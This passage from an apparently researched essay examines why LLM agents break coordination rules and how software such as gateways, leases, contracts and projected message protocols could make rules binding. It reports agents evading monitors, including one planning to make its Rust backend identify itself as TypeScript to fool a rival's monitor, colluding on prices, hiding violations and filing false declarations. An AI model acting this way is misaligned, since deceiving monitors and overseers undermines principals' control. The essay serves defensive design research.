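Much of this behaviour could be misunderstanding or incapacity. Cursor's agents failed to take locks and also forgot to release them, though an agent gains nothing by holding a lock it has finished with. Missing information can also produce violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on tasks where an ordinary-looking action would break an organisation's policy. The agents broke the policy in 95.3% of risky cases when they hadn't been told about it, and in 40.7% when their instructions included it. Even then, they lacked some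 facts they needed to apply it, so many of the remaining violations may not have been deliberate.

Confusion about the rules is a weaker explanation for recent models in simple games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) included a control game in which cooperating is always the player's best choice. Three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time, while models without reasoning did not show the same understanding. Confusion is therefore an unlikely cause when one of these three models defects in a game where defecting benefits the player.

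Tewolde and colleagues also searched agents' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification and almost never found a misunderstanding of the rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the agents understood the rules, because an agent that has misread a rule usually won't say so.

The agents in the contest and the price agreements seem to have understood what they were doing. The Rust agent thought about how its criterion would appear to the others, and the sellers explained why a price war would hurt them. Collusion under the written ban is harder to interpret, because a firm might drift towards one product without recognising that it was dividing the market. Sending firms the same notices without fines would help to settle this. If collusion still fell sharply, that would show the firms had mainly needed to be told what counted as a violation.

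Other experiments could separate the explanations more generally:

| Change to the experiment | If agents misunderstand or can't comply | If agents are evading the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the rule and supply any missing facts | Violations fall | Violations continue |
| Make violations more profitable | Little change | Violations rise |
| Announce that a program will check certain actions | Little change | Violations fall or move to unchecked actions |
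| Ask agents to report what they did | They report violations openly | They leave violations out or disguise them |

No single test is decisive. For example, announcing checks may remind a forgetful agent of the rule, and an agent that suspects it is in an experiment may behave better than usual.

Some agents may break a rule that they understand, can follow and have no wish to evade, because they put their principal's instructions first. The firms were told to make a profit, the Rust agent was told to produce a Rust backend, and the offender in the simulated town had a prompt that encouraged crime. Researchers could test this explanation by telling agents that the protocol takes priority over the task. If violations then stopped, the agents had been breaking the rules to follow their principals' instructions.

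## What would make a protocol binding on language-model agents?

A rule in an agent's prompt competes with everything else in the prompt, including the task. Several recent proposals therefore move rules into the software around the model. The model only produces text, and this software reads the text and carries out actions such as deleting a file or sending a message, so it can also block them.

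*Global Coherence* (2026) describes this division of work. The model proposes a change, and the software accepts, repairs or rejects it after checking, for example, whether the agent is authorized to make it and whether the agent's information is still current. This is regimentation applied to actions as well as messages. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) adds rules that follow information from one agent to another. Such a rule could stop an agent from publishing a confidential file's contents, even if it got them from another agent. These checks bind an agent only if it has no other way to perform the action.

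### Fixing the order of messages

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) rules out deadlock, in which agents wait for messages that will never come. A developer writes one description of the whole conversation, including who sends what to whom and who makes each decision. Software then derives a separate program for each agent from it, a step called projection.

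Suppose a coder sends a draft to a reviewer. As long as the reviewer isn't satisfied, it sends comments, and the coder revises the draft and sends it back. Projection produces these two programs:

| Reviewer's program | Coder's program |
|---|---|
| Receive the draft and check it. | Write a draft and send it. |
| If it isn't satisfactory, send "continue" and then comments. | Wait for "continue" or "stop". |
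| Receive the new draft, check it and decide again. | After "continue", receive the comments, revise the draft, send it and wait again. |
| If it is satisfactory, send "stop" and finish. | After "stop", finish. |

The developer's description doesn't include "continue" or "stop". Projection adds them because only the reviewer can tell whether there will be another round. Without them, the coder would wait for comments even after the reviewer had approved the draft.

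The language models only fill in the steps between messages, such as writing the draft or judging it. The messages still arrive in the right order even if the reviewer approves a broken program or falsely says it has read it, or the coder sends back the same draft unchanged. Bollig and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that any run that has started can still be completed, whatever the models answer.

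Even with this guarantee, a run may never finish. If the reviewer never approves the work, the loop continues forever unless the developer limits the number of rounds. A call to a model that never returns also leaves the other agent waiting, and the authors leave such calls to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover what an agent does within a step. If the coder can run commands on a shared server, it can delete the reviewer's files without sending any message out of order.

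A developer can also require a person's approval before an action, and projection preserves that order. But the developer has to put the approval where it can block the action. In the paper's opening example, a planner sends a plan to a human reviewer and then, without waiting for an answer, to the agent that carries it out. The review affects the final summary but can't stop the plan from being carried out.

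Bollig and colleagues also had models write workflows of this kind for an arithmetic problem. All ten of GPT-4.1's workflows passed the software's checks on the first attempt and ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer.

### Limiting what an agent may use

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, start from a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The Contract Net settles which agent does a task, while Ye and Tan's contracts set the limits within which an agent may do it. A contract has seven parts, shown here for an agent that has to fix a bug:

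| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | The bug report and the code |
| Output | A corrected program and a short explanation |
| Skills | Editing files and running tests, but not managing user accounts |
| Resource limits | 50,000 tokens and three rounds of review |
| Time limit | 30 minutes |
| Success criteria | Tests pass (weight 0.6), reviewer approves (0.3), manual is up to date (0.1); the total must reach 0.8 |
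| Termination conditions | A limit is reached or the principal cancels |

A program that passes the tests and the review scores 0.9, which fulfils the contract. One that passes the tests and has an up-to-date manual but hasn't passed the review scores only 0.7. Every contract ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled, so it is always clear when an agent has to release the resources it was using. An agent can issue subcontracts, but their budgets can't add up to more than its own.

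In the main experiment, a coder and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems, with and without a contract. The contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Without it, the agents had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract cut average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, but the agents solved 37 problems instead of 42. That difference could be due to chance, though the experiment is too small to rule out a real loss. The agents under contract used only 7% of their token budget on average, so the reduction probably came mostly from the limit on rounds and from telling agents about their budget.

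In another experiment, three agents researched 50 topics, and their combined budgets never exceeded the total. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count a call's tokens only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but can't stop one that goes over budget while running.

A contract could prevent some sabotage by leaving account management out of an agent's skills. Ye and Tan didn't test this, because their experiments were about spending, tool use and quality, and their agents had no reason to attack each other.

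### Specifying how agents work together

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that designers should specify coordination separately from the agents, so that they can change one without changing the other. Their specification covers seven things:

- which agents take part, and the format of their inputs and outputs
- who may send messages to whom
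- who makes each decision
- when agents act
- how the system combines their answers
- when it stops
- what happens if an agent fails or keeps disagreeing

They compared five structures on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. All five structures used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools. The error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09.

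| Structure | Error | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work in sequence, each building on the last | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Agents work independently and the system averages their answers | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| One agent divides the question among specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Agents criticise each other's answers and revise their own | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Agents revise their answers until they roughly agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

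The market prices had an error of 0.152. The paired tests found no statistically significant difference between any two structures, and by the paper's estimate, confirming that forced agreement does worse would take about 500 questions. The differences in cost are clearer. The experiment can't show which structure prevents destructive conflict, because forecasters don't change each other's work.

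Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also describe how meaning can drift as agents pass on information in ordinary language, a failure that is hard to prevent by specifying who talks to whom. For example, one agent reports that a module is "mostly unused", the next describes it as "unused", and a third concludes that it is safe to delete. Each message is in the right format and arrives in the right order. The experiment didn't measure drift, but a sensible precaution is to keep the original statement where every later agent has to read it.

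Richer messages can help agents that want to coordinate. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), agents in a simulated supply chain shared how their orders would change if conditions changed. This cut total costs by 42% compared with sharing only orders and reasons. But the protocol doesn't oblige any agent to act on what it learns.

### How strict should the software be?

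*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on strictness. A language model designed a coordination protocol for each of 48 tasks. A conventional program then searched each protocol for deadlocks and other faults, and the model repaired any the program found. Thirty protocols passed the first time, and none needed more than four repairs.

They then ran the tasks under four arrangements, 432 times each with the same model, GPT-5 mini:

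| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or an endless loop |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only have a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| Agents have the protocol in their prompts | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Software also rejects messages and locks that aren't in the protocol | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| A mediating program handles all messages and locks for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |

The mediator prevented the most deadlocks, but agents completed far fewer tasks with it than with the lighter checks. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, and runs often stalled on the last few objectives. The lighter checks left agents free to work around the failure.

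Enforcement mattered more with a weaker model, which lowered average completion by about 15 percentage points under the two arrangements with enforcement and by 30 to 36 points under the others. The agents in these tasks had compatible goals, so the results don't show how strict the rules should be when agents have reason to evade them.

### A design for three contradictory orders

No one appears to have tested these mechanisms together on agents with incompatible instructions. The untested design below applies them to Anthropic's three agents, each of which had orders to move the same Python backend to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript).

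Those agents had full control of the server, but here only a program called the gateway can change it. Agents can work freely on their own copies of the code, but they have to send any change to the server through the gateway, which works as follows:

1. Before changing anything, an agent declares what it will change, what result it wants and whose orders it is following. It does this in fixed fields, such as "backend language: Rust".
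2. The gateway compares the declaration with all the others in force. Two declarations conflict if they give different values for the same field.
3. If there is no conflict, the gateway grants the agent a lease, which is the exclusive right to change the server for 30 minutes. The agent has to apply again if it needs longer.
4. If there is a conflict, the gateway suspends any lease involved, restores the last working version and sends the declarations to the principals and the project's owner.
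5. The backend stays in Python until the owner records a decision. The gateway then grants leases only for the chosen migration and cancels the other tasks.

Suppose the Rust agent gets a lease at 10:00 and the Go agent files its declaration at 10:05. The gateway stops the migration and asks the owner. An ordinary lock would let whichever agent came first go ahead. Taking turns wouldn't settle the dispute either. *CoAgent*, a system for agents that share files or servers, counts a result as correct if the agents could have produced it by working one after another. Three migrations in a row would pass this test and leave the backend in whichever language came last.

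The lease deals with agents that crash or fail to release a lock, as Cursor's did. Each lease has a number, and the gateway rejects changes made under an old number. If the Rust agent hangs at 10:10 and resumes at 10:40, it can't overwrite the work of an agent that has since taken the lease.

Most of the design comes from earlier research:

| Part of the design | Classical idea | What it supplies |
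|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Electronic institutions | A change has no effect until the software accepts it. |
| Declaration | Agent communication languages and public commitments | Others can compare what an agent announced with what it did. |
| Conflict check | State-oriented domains | Goals conflict when no state of the server satisfies both. |
| Lease | Social laws | Agents take turns without having to negotiate. |
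| Referral | Authority to concede | Only someone entitled to give up a goal does so. |
| Python until the owner decides | Disagreement outcome | Everyone can tell in advance what happens without a deal. |

The principals can still bargain after the referral. They might agree to a performance test or a coin toss, and this time they would have consented to the risk of losing. Once they have settled on a language, a Contract Net could assign the work to the agent best placed to do it.

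Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff (2026) built a small version of the declaration and conflict check in *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems*. One simulated agent planned a production run that would use 92% of a factory's peak power from 14:00 to 16:00. Another's goal was to keep use below 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. Claude turned both statements into a fixed format, and a conventional program found the conflict before production began and suggested delaying the run until 17:00. This was a single example, and the system only gives advice.

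There is good reason not to leave this check to the agents. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that leading models were good at detecting contradictions in their instructions when asked, but usually didn't mention them when carrying out the instructions.

If the gateway works correctly and is the only way to change the server, two agents can't change it at once. Once the gateway has found a conflict, no agent can continue its migration until the owner decides. These guarantees don't depend on the agents' goodwill, but finding the conflict depends on honest declarations. An agent could declare a "speed improvement" and then install a Rust backend. This concern is realistic because one of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 agents planned to make its Rust backend identify itself as TypeScript to fool a rival's monitoring program. The gateway could check the language of each new version, but many other false declarations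 would be harder to catch.

Agents could also exploit the referral. Since a conflict leaves the backend in Python, an agent whose principal prefers Python could file a conflicting declaration just to block the others. The gateway could require proof that a principal had ordered the change, but that wouldn't show whether the principal was sincere.

Taking away the agents' full control of the server might prevent most of the sabotage by itself. A fair test would therefore compare the full design with a version that changes only the agents' access. It should measure how often the owner gets to decide and how often agents damage each other's work.

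### What the design would cost

The most obvious drawback is delay. Three agents that could have finished a migration in an afternoon may wait until the next morning for an answer. Frequent false alarms would add to the delay, and if the gateway refers ten conflicts a day and only one is real, the owner may start approving requests without reading them.

Leases also slow down agents whose goals are compatible. On ten tasks with shared data, *CoAgent* reports that agents using conventional locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one at a time, and deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial. Without coordination, agents were fast, but only 13% of trials succeeded. CoAgent's method, which notifies agents of conflicting changes so they can repair their work, was 1.4 times as fast as working one at a time.

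Separate leases for different parts of the server would reduce waiting but would not prevent every conflict. In one of CoAgent's examples, an agent was replacing a faulty version of a program wherever it was running. Before it finished, a second agent copied the faulty version into a new test installation. The agents never changed the same thing, and both reported success.

The design is also rigid. Its conflict check covers only the fields that someone thought to include in the form. If two agents plan incompatible changes to how the backend stores dates and the form has no field for this, the gateway will let both proceed. If the form has too many fields, the gateway will report conflicts that the agents could easily have settled themselves.

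Everyone also depends on whoever runs the gateway. The operator decides what counts as a conflict and who counts as the owner, and can read every declaration. One company's departments may accept this, but rival firms would probably want an independent operator. If the gateway breaks down, nobody can change the server. An agent that obtained the gateway's credentials would have more power than any agent in Anthropic's experiment, because the others couldn't fight back.

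Enforcing a bad rule can do more harm than leaving it in the prompt, where an agent might notice the mistake and ignore it. If the gateway lists the wrong person as owner, it will enforce that person's decisions. If it suspends all changes during a dispute and the server starts losing customers' data, it will also block the repair. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), which also checks actions before agents carry them out, has no human override in its formal model. This design would need an override that only humans could use, because an agent with access to it could declare an emergency whenever it was losing a dispute.
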